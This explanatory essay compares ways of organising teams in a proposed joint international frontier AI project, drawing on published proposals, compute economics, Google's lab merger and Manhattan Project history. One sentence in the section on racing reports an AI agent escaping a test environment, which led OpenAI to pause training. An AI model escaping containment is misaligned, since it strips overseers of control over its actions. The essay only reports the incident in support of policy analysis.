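# How to organise the teams inside a joint international frontier AI project

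## What a joint AI project is and how its teams could be arranged

A joint international frontier AI project is a proposed organisation through which several governments would sponsor and oversee a single effort to build the most capable general-purpose AI. "Frontier AI" means the most advanced systems at a given time. No such project exists as of December 2026. The idea is about a decade old. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to a 2017 summit in Geneva, where the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly suggested it. CERN is a physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone.

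Governments founding a joint AI project would have to agree on membership, funding, voting rights and how to organise staff into teams. The project could run one integrated team, with all staff under one chain of command regardless of nationality. It could run competing teams of mixed nationality that pursue the same goal separately, and compare their results. It could let each member state staff and direct a national team. Or it could adopt a staged structure, with separate teams during research and one team for the large training effort that follows.

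### What the project would do

The central task would be the training run, which produces the model. Engineers feed text, images and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its output. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having to train it.

"Compute" means the chips, and the running time on them, needed to train, test and run models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million, and the cost of the cluster it runs on at roughly ten times as much. If the trend held, he expected runs to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, which is his main financial argument for sharing the cost. He also noted that the most capable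 systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's machines during that time. This constrains any team structure, because ten teams can share a data centre for small experiments but cannot each use most of it for months.

Proposals differ in how much AI development they would leave outside the project. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Member states would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, imagines a looser civilian project that starts with a few companies and countries and becomes the leading developer over time,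 while private firms continue developing AI alongside it.

### Why people propose one

Racing means giving up safety or care to reach a capability before a rival does. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the present situation as a race in which companies wish, or claim to wish, to go slower and spend more on safety, but each expects the others to overtake it if it does. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and says that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

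A project that absorbed the leading developers would remove most of those rivals. Brundage adds that a very large lead limits the danger from small outsiders who cut corners, because they could not catch up even by ignoring safety. Forethought values the lead because it would let the project stop, and thinks that stopping for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Both arguments concern rivals outside the project, but two teams inside it might treat each other no better than two companies do if each hopes its own design will be chosen for the big training run.

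Rivalry also divides expertise between companies. Brundage points out that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one developer today, and perhaps not the one with the most capable system. He would like companies to probe each other's models for weaknesses, but when he wrote, competitors generally did not allow this before release. This is a good reason to bring the experts into one organisation. It is less clear whether they should work in one team, because someone who helped build a system may be badly placed to find its flaws.

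Governments have their own interest in control. Forethought wants no single country to control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and argues that the members of a coalition would insist on checks because each would fear the others. Belfield ranked three ways for Western countries to build advanced AI on seven properties. The three options were private companies, one national government, and a US-led partnership with allies. The partnership came first on five properties: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse, and avoiding an adversarial race. It came second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility. These ranks are one author's judgement, not measurements.

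Others share the doubt about feasibility. Finke thinks that a global project might need more coordination between states than any earlier venture has achieved, and that states may hesitate to create a body that could become powerful relative to any one of them. Forethought, which tentatively favours a project, lists bureaucracy among its drawbacks, along with the concentration of power and the difficulty of keeping secrets among more parties. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers to leave development to companies that operate under a host government's rules and whose shares are open to people and governments worldwide. He takes no position on whether one such company would be better than several, which is the choice between one team and many at the scale of an industry.

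### Four choices that make a team structure

A team structure is defined by who employs the staff, who controls the compute, who may see whose work, and who decides what gets trained.

A project might hire researchers directly, borrow them on secondment, or leave them where they are and sign contracts with their companies, as Forethought suggests. Researchers on secondment stay employed by their home state or company and expect to return. Whoever employs the researchers sets their pay and promotion and can call them home.

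Control of compute depends partly on where the data centres are and partly on who decides which teams can use them and when. Forethought would put half of the data centres in the US and the rest in other founding states. Brundage mentions a joint venture in which companies share a power supply and physical security but keep separate chips. A team that must ask a central office for computing time works under different pressures from a team that has its own compute.

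Access rules determine whether nominally separate teams are separate in practice. Brundage suggests trying "segmentation", in which each employee knows only some of the project's algorithmic secrets, to limit the damage one leaker or defector could do. He concedes that it would strain the project's culture and that too much of it could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Access rules don't have to follow the organisation chart, since one employer may restrict what its own teams can share with each other, and two employers may share all their code.

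Last, someone has to choose which design gets the large training run, because the project cannot scale up every design. Brundage expects this choice to be hard and would rely on safety frameworks the participants worked out beforehand. A research director could make the choice, or a board of governments, or each national laboratory for itself.

The table gives the typical answer of each structure.

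| | Integrated team | Competing teams | National teams | Staged structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The project | The project or its contractors | Each member state or its companies | Home employers or the project during research; the project for the large run |
| Who controls the compute | One central office | A central office that gives each team a share | Each state, mostly on its own soil | Shares for the research teams, then nearly everything for the single run |
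| Who may see whose work | All cleared staff | Only the team itself, until a comparison | Only the state itself, plus whatever it agrees to pass on | Only the team itself during research, then everyone on the run |
| Who decides what gets trained | The project's leadership | The leadership, after comparing the teams | Each state, for its own part or version | The leadership, when the teams merge |

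Suppose a researcher finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. In an integrated team, colleagues can use the method the same week. With competing teams, the leadership has to choose between sharing it, which helps the whole project, and letting the finders keep the advantage they earned. In a national team, the researcher's government may want a say in whether the method is shared with other countries. Under a staged structure, the method could stay with its team for months and reach everyone else when the teams merge.

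An actual project could mix these pure forms. For example, a common staff might work on machines located in and controlled by different countries, or a project with national payrolls might open all its code to everyone. A project's answers to the four questions therefore matter more than the label on its structure.

### What the main proposals settle

Most published proposals answer only some of these questions. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility with sole permission to train models above a set amount of compute. Scientists would work in compartments, undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and accept a ban on similar work after leaving. This looks like an integrated team divided into compartments. However, the paper acknowledges that diverse research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.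 It therefore allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with independent scientific direction, although this would somewhat weaken security and control. MAGIC could thus become a very different organisation without any change to its treaty.

Forethought's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity and of the votes, and the other founding members would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models, would receive 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The founding members would also hold parts of the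 encrypted weights and switches to shut down the data centres. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this arrangement is meant to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day.

Forethought proposes that the project contract out the building of the AI to "one or more companies", such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One company would probably form an integrated team. Three could form competing teams, or a staged structure if they merged their efforts for the large training run. Forethought's examples of major decisions are the model's basic aims, releasing its weights and deploying it. If arranging the teams counts as an ordinary decision, the US could settle it alone.

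Brundage's "CERN for AI" is mostly about sequence, with security first, safety research second and scaling capabilities third. He lists nine questions that his definition leaves open, including which countries take part, how they make decisions and whether to build on existing companies. The list does not include how to divide the project's own staff into teams, though his ideas on segmentation and on companies testing each other's systems are relevant to it. Much of Belfield's proposal concerns members and costs. He models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a lead contractor works with subcontractors and allied states join in three tiers according to what they pay. The tiers affect which states receive technology and which can bid for work. He would carry out the frontier training runs at one cluster, and he warns that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

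The exception is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It describes the teams of a European-led institution as well as its membership, weighted votes and boards. Most of the less sensitive work would go to distributed programmes. A programme director with wide freedom over grants and partners would coordinate universities and firms across Europe for five to seven years. In-house teams, often in secure surroundings, would handle sensitive work and work that needs people in the same place for a long time, such as scaling up large models. The institution would put at least a quarter of its compute and staff spending into foundational research. Engineers who follow all the programmes would keep them aligned.

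The resulting split resembles a staged structure in which distributed research feeds a concentrated effort. But Petropoulos and colleagues divide the work by its sensitivity and the structure of the problem, and do not build the institution around teams racing to the same result. Nationality matters mainly because they want to spread distributed programmes, and their funding, across many member countries. Their blueprint is for a European catch-up effort, so it does not have to absorb several leading laboratories with their own staff, code and habits.

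At the far end of the range, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the US and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. One clause mentions a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the conditions under which states might later lift the restrictions. Finke takes up the suggestion and argues that such a project could better balance development and safety research, but treats it as a single body.

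Proposals for a joint project leave out how teams would be organised, probably because their writers hope to persuade governments and so start with what governments negotiate over, which is votes, money and access. Brundage himself says that the lack of a detailed plan is the biggest obstacle to support. Still, two projects with the same members and voting rules could differ completely in their engineers' daily work.

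### Where things stood in December 2026

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, no international body ran a frontier AI effort, and no national government was publicly known to run one. Since then, governments and companies have moved closer on safety but have not merged any development. In September 2026, just after meeting leaders of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, President Trump announced a White House accord with the industry, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes as voluntary. Days later he named four officials to head a "Super Intelligence Force", which takes its name from his administration's new term for AI. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

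Agreements between states have stayed equally far from joint development. The US and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision in October, but its aims are faster scientific discovery, wider access to advanced computing for researchers and new ways of funding science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising some outside testing and shared warnings of serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

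The laboratories have talked mostly about common rules. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes plans for a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American brokers, an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further by proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how capable their systems become, and prove their safeguards adequate before passing each one. As Constantin points out, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Laboratories that accepted such limits would still keep their own staff, chips and secrets, and would choose their own training runs within the limits.

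## The case for one integrated team

Supporters of an integrated team expect it to be safer than the alternatives because it would not be competing with another team in the project to build the same model first. The project's few safety and security experts can work on every system it builds, its guards have one set of weights to protect, and it does not have to divide its compute among teams.

MAGIC, the published proposal nearest to this view, argues for a single site. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that an advanced system could gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, so an inspector who sees only the finished model would come too late. They want overseers to watch every large run from the inside and be able to abort it, which is easier at one facility with one programme of training runs than at several.

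### How MAGIC would use its monopoly

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading system when the proposal appeared in 2023. Its researchers would look for designs that people can interpret and keep within known limits, instead of moving on to a larger model. They would increase capability slowly, and only after proving the current models safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for new evidence. Meanwhile, cloud computing companies would block large training runs everywhere else.

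Waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage in a competition. Hausenloy and colleagues write of a "safety tax", meaning that giving a system internet access and more compute makes it more capable and easier to sell, so competition favours the less safe version. A single team can forgo those gains without falling behind a rival inside the project. Two teams would each have to guess whether the other was forgoing them too. How much this would revive racing depends on what a team loses when its rival wins.

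However, MAGIC's research plan carries a large risk. The consortium would restrict current methods of training large models in favour of new architectures, although Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial evidence for the safer designs. If the directors chose the wrong architecture, nobody else would be allowed to try another. An integrated team can reduce this risk by funding several lines of research, but the same few leaders would still decide which lines to close. The proposal's fallback of several independent laboratories addresses this problem better, but it gives up the single team.

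The argument about scarce experts is easier to accept. Safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a joint project set aside the same share but split it equally among three teams, each safety group would have 2 per cent and could not run an experiment that needed more, whereas a single group could put the full 6 per cent into one experiment. A single group would also know the code behind every model, so after finding a flaw in one, it would know where to look in the next. However, the project would lose independent review.

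A single system is easier to secure than several. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one team, independently of the others. With three teams, the chance that at least one loses its weights that year is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27 per cent. A single site can also concentrate its spending on protection. MAGIC would keep its sensitive systems off the internet, on specialised encrypted hardware, behind biometric locks and security patrols.

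However, if everyone on an integrated team can see everything, one person can leak all of it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that large projects can keep secrets. It is an awkward precedent for an international project, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. MAGIC's compartments would limit what one such person could take, but they would also bring back some of the duplicated work that integration should remove, because researchers in one compartment may not know that another has already tried their idea.

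MAGIC would also concentrate a great deal of power. The proposal has many controls on outside developers and on MAGIC's own scientists, but little detail on who could overrule its directors. Competing teams would not solve this if the same directors chose the winner and held its weights. An integrated team can work under outside checks, such as Forethought's plan for founding members to hold parts of the encrypted weights. Its weakness is that governments would learn what the model can do from that team alone, with no second team of comparable skill to contradict it.

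### What it costs to split the compute

The cost of dividing the compute can be estimated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then related a model's capability, *C*, to the number of operations used to train it, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability.

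Now suppose that a project divides its compute equally among *n* teams whose algorithms are equally good. Each team can match today's undivided team once algorithms have become *n* times as efficient. At a sixfold gain a year, the wait in years is

*t* = ln *n* / ln 6

For three teams, this is 1.10 / 1.79 = 0.61 years, or about seven months. The next table gives the wait in months for other numbers of teams and rates of progress.

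| Number of equal teams | Fourfold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Ninefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 13 |

The fourfold rate comes from the LLaMA 2 family alone, and the ninefold rate from following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no gain to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, three teams would each be a little over three months behind. With no gain, better algorithms would never make up for the missing compute.

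The seven-month figure also holds only if the smaller team's compute stays fixed while it catches up. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, counting growth in compute as well as better algorithms. Splitting the compute three ways would lower each team's capability by *k* ln 3, or 0.18 units, which is about four months of progress at that rate. This is roughly the gap between the best and tenth-best models in late 2025, which was about 0.2 units.

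These calculations leave out what could be a larger disadvantage, because they assume the small team's algorithms would improve as fast as the large team's. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need both researchers and compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. The exponents add up to one, so a team with a third of the researchers and compute makes progress at a third of the speed. If it had to rely on its own discoveries, its efficiency would rise by a factor of only 1.8 a year, and seven months would become 22.

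In this model, three such teams would lose nothing if they never repeated each other's work and shared every result immediately, since their thirds would add up to the whole. Most of the loss comes from duplicated experiments and withheld results, so separate teams that share their code might lose little. Teams that withhold their findings until a comparison would lose much more.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and help much only in large ones. His invented example is a design that saves 10 per cent of the compute in a small run but 75 per cent in a run 100,000 times larger. A team with a small share of the compute might test such an idea, see almost no benefit and drop it. But a shortage of compute can also encourage invention. Epoch AI,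 a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that laboratories with little compute have reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and gives DeepSeek in China as an example. Developers with very large runs may prefer proven methods because a failed run costs them so much more. An integrated team with all the compute would therefore be best able to test a bold idea at scale, but it might also be the least willing to try.

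### Final runs or experiments

The harm from splitting the project into three teams also depends on how the compute is used. If most of it goes to one final training run, three teams will end up with three smaller models. If most of it goes to experiments, each team may still have enough compute for a full-sized run, and the bigger concern is that all three will repeat the same experiments.

Recent evidence points towards experiments. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That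 total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards, according to backslashN in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

Such a run is small compared with the company's budget. If we roughly assume that a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $140 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. One run of this size would cost about 3 per cent of even half that bill. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023.

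OpenAI's spending followed a similar pattern in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, including the trial runs that prepare for a final run. If the project needed a tenth of its yearly compute all at once, it would still use every machine for about five weeks. But teams can take turns over five weeks more easily than over most of a year.

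On these figures, a third of a leading developer's compute would be enough to train most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. That weakens the claim that only an undivided project would have enough compute for a frontier training run. The argument about experiments still holds, and it is stronger where teams hide their results. According to Epoch AI, a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. A project with three closed teams would do much of the exploratory work three times.

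The balance could shift back towards final runs. Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, and someone replying in backslashN's thread noted that the largest may well have used more. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute with each generation until GPT-5. It expected that growth to resume because companies had kept building data centres and so had more compute relative to the size of their runs.

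Training that needs less compute could also weaken MAGIC's monopoly. backslashN worries that agreements based on counting chips will fail if a frontier model needs very little compute, because developers outside the agreement could hide such a small run. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and would lower the legal limit over time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup>, the level at which Scher and colleagues would set their ban, in about two and a half years.

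Losing seven months matters only if the project has rivals to stay ahead of. If MAGIC were the only developer, as its founders would want, slower progress would do little harm and might give safety researchers more time. The compute argument for one team is therefore strongest when the project has capable outside rivals.

### Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind

Google has tried both separate and integrated AI teams. Until April 2023 its parent company, Alphabet, had two major AI research groups, the Brain team inside Google Research and DeepMind in London. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes their different reputations. DeepMind was famous for the Go program AlphaGo and the protein program AlphaFold, and colleagues saw it as a place for ideas that had no direct use in Google's products. Google Research had developed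 the transformer, the design underlying modern chatbots.

By 2022 the work of DeepMind and Google Research overlapped. DeepMind had trained the language models Gopher and Chinchilla, while Google Research had trained LaMDA and PaLM. Two groups with the same owner were separately learning to build the same kind of system. It is hard to tell how much of this was waste. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla showed that developers were making their models too large for the amount of data they used, which was also true of PaLM.

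Google merged the groups less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that "one focused team" with Google's computing resources would speed up progress considerably. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind led the merged team. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams.

In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Pichai told employees that the merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". He also credited the merger of Google's machine learning infrastructure teams with faster decisions and better allocation of compute. Some teams in Google Research were still building models, and he moved that work to Google DeepMind so that the models needing the most compute would be built in one place. Google still kept some AI researchers in a separate Google Research, with a mandate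 for computing systems, basic machine learning and applied science.

Pichai also moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. This applied the argument about scarce experts in favour of an integrated team. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central Trust and Safety group outside the laboratory. Pichai's note is weak evidence that any of this worked, because he was justifying a further merger and gave no figures for speed, cost or safety before and after the first one.

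The merged laboratory's later record is uneven. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, but the next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release dates, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Three engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritise coding. One said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat while competitors moved ahead on coding. Gemini's co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper for Anthropic. In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became chairman, and Dean left the company.

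Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reports that half a dozen current and former employees said poor morale was contributing to the delays. Some blamed Google's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its models, and others blamed the strain of being behind. Google denied that morale was holding back its models, and said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The slump was also short. In late October the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, though only selected users had access to the model.

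Little of this can be attributed to the merger. Google was behind before it. With one main laboratory for building models, Google took the lead two and a half years after the merger, then fell back and recovered. Its spending, leadership and competitors also changed over those years. The merger did end the separate building of large models, and Pichai's claim that this saved time is plausible. The missed deadlines do not show that merging was a mistake, since OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google in coding without running rival laboratories internally.

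The coding decision does show how one leadership's mistake can hold back a whole laboratory. One engineer told Nolan that months pass before anyone recognises such an error, and that correcting it "becomes political". A second team with its own budget might have prioritised coding earlier, or might have pursued the same chat users. Competitors' success exposed Google's error, but an integrated project with a world monopoly would have no competitors and would have to look for its own mistakes.

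Dissent would also be harder at MAGIC than at Google. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the Pentagon agreement, and a group in London began campaigning for a union. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the agreement after months of objecting internally. Staff who had lost confidence in Google could also find similar work at another laboratory. MAGIC's scientists could not do similar work anywhere else, so any who thought the directors were wrong would have to persuade them or leave the field.

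## The case for several competing teams

Nobody yet knows how to build a very capable AI that people can control, so supporters of competing teams argue that a project backing one research direction may spend years on the wrong one. Its leaders would also find it hard to judge their only team without another of similar skill for comparison. Even a team with a sound plan might be badly run, and founding governments cannot predict which managers will do well.

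In the 1950s, several economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, applied the argument from uncertainty to weapons. They objected to fixing a whole design before development began. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) examined developing several designs at once instead. He thought the case for this was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for much less than the cost of the whole system.

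### The odds with three attempts

If three teams try independent approaches that each have a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or about 22 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent. A fourth team raises this to 87 per cent and a fifth to 92 per cent. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that RAND's researchers also found that attempts after the third or fourth added much less.

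The approaches are unlikely to be fully independent. All three might assume, for example, that today's methods will keep producing better models as compute grows. Let *a* be the chance that the shared assumption is true, and suppose that every approach fails if it is false. If each approach still has an overall chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* approaches works is

*P* = *a* [1 − (1 − *p*/*a*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

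The table gives the result for three approaches with a 40 per cent chance each.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|
| 100% | 78% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the approaches all succeed or all fail together, so two of the teams add nothing. A joint project could end up in the lower rows of this table, because it would recruit from a few laboratories whose researchers have read the same papers and have often worked for each other's employers.

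The 78 per cent figure also depends on each team having as many people and chips as a single team would have had. If the project splits a fixed budget three ways, each team's chance of success will fall. Assuming the teams' chances are independent, the project's overall chance stays at 40 per cent if each team's chance is 15.7 per cent (1 − 0.6<sup>1/3</sup>). If each team has a 20 per cent chance, the overall chance rises to 49 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, because serious work on the approach needs more than a third of the budget, the overall chance falls to 27 per cent.

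The two problems can also combine. If three teams each have a 20 per cent chance of success overall, and share an assumption that is as likely to be false as true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39 per cent. The project would have a slightly better chance if it gave everything to one team.

A project can try several approaches without separate teams. The director of an integrated team could assign a third of the staff to each of three approaches and have the same odds of success, while everyone shared code and equipment. Separate teams improve the odds only if their leaders choose approaches that differ more from each other than the three a single director would choose. They plausibly would, since a single director judges every proposal by the same beliefs about what works. But this depends on the project appointing leaders who disagree with each other, which it might not do.

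### Paying to find out

Nelson worked through an example with fighter aircraft, which Scherer later extended in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of being good. The Air Force finishes one design, choosing a good one if it has any.

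With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million (10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100). The table compares this with other strategies, and its last column adds $1 million for every month the Air Force waits.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
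| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because spending the extra $10 million makes the Air Force less likely to have to finish a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three at once is best. Scherer points out that Nelson overlooked the option in the last row, which is to test one design and start another only if the first disappoints. This is the slowest of the five strategies but the cheapest to build, and it becomes the best if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

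The case for several teams therefore depends heavily on urgency. A world monopoly such as MAGIC could save money by having a single team try approaches one after another. A project with strong outside rivals has more reason to try them in parallel, although dividing its compute would also hurt it more.

Leaders need not fix the number of attempts at the start. In one of Scherer's calculations, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts with 6 attempts and, if every attempt keeps failing, runs 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17 more in the following periods, a total of 60. Few sponsors could pay for 60 AI teams, but a joint project could open with two and add a third if both got stuck, provided its budget rules allowed this.

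Early work accounts for a larger share of the cost in AI than in Nelson's fighters. His prototype is cheap compared with the finished aircraft, whereas final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Testing one idea in a small run may be cheap, but a complete rival research programme is expensive. Nelson's reasoning therefore supports taking several designs as far as a decisive test and then dropping most of them, much more strongly than it supports funding three full laboratories for the life of the project. The test has to be large enough to be informative, since the benefits of some algorithms appear only in large runs.

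### A standard of comparison

When a training run finishes three months late, the project's leaders need to know whether the problem was hard or the team was slow. If there is only one team, they have to rely mainly on that team's explanation. If a second team of similar size finished the same task on time, they have a reason to look more closely at the first team's work.

In 2026, two capable organisations got very different results on the same problem, matrix multiplication. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*<sup>ω</sup> steps, and mathematicians had spent decades lowering the exponent ω. Google DeepMind brought it just below 2.3712 in August. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that no lower exponent is possible. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls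 that he had never considered that someone might prove 2.25 optimal. A sponsor who funded only DeepMind might have taken its August result for the limit of what AI could do. The comparison does not show why the results differed, since the two companies may have used very different amounts of compute.

Supporters expect such gaps even between teams with identical budgets. A team's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire and promote, how to clean data, how to debug a failed run and when to abandon an idea. No founding plan can get all of these right. If the speeds of equally funded teams follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the fastest of three will typically be about 17 per cent faster than average. This advantage grows in proportion to the spread.

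The project's leaders benefit from competing teams only if they identify the best one and then either give it more resources or teach its methods to the others. One comparison is weak evidence, because a team can win by luck or because the task suited it. If progress is proportional to resources, a team with a third of them also remains far behind a single undivided team, even if it is 17 per cent faster than average. Comparison is therefore most useful early, while there is still time to act on it.

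### Implosion at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of parallel development. In 1942 its leaders had five methods for producing the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, and could not tell which would be ready first. James Conant, a scientist overseeing the work, warned that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times. Centrifuges, which separate out the kind of uranium a bomb can use, were among the favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later.

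The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos had the same problem when choosing between designs. Its main design was a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to start a chain reaction. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Unlike artillery, implosion was new, so the laboratory treated it as a backup and put most of its effort into a plutonium gun.

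In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium made in a reactor. Plutonium atoms sometimes split without being struck, and in this material they did so five times as often as in an earlier sample made in a cyclotron. According to the US Department of Energy's history, the cause was plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium stays in a reactor. In a gun-type bomb, it would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had come together, making the bomb fizzle. After three more months of measurements, the leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July.

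Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised it around implosion within two weeks. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), General Leslie Groves, who led the whole project, did not want to waste the time and money already spent on making plutonium. One new division designed the implosion bomb and another designed its explosives. They successfully tested the bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, a day short of a year after the decision.

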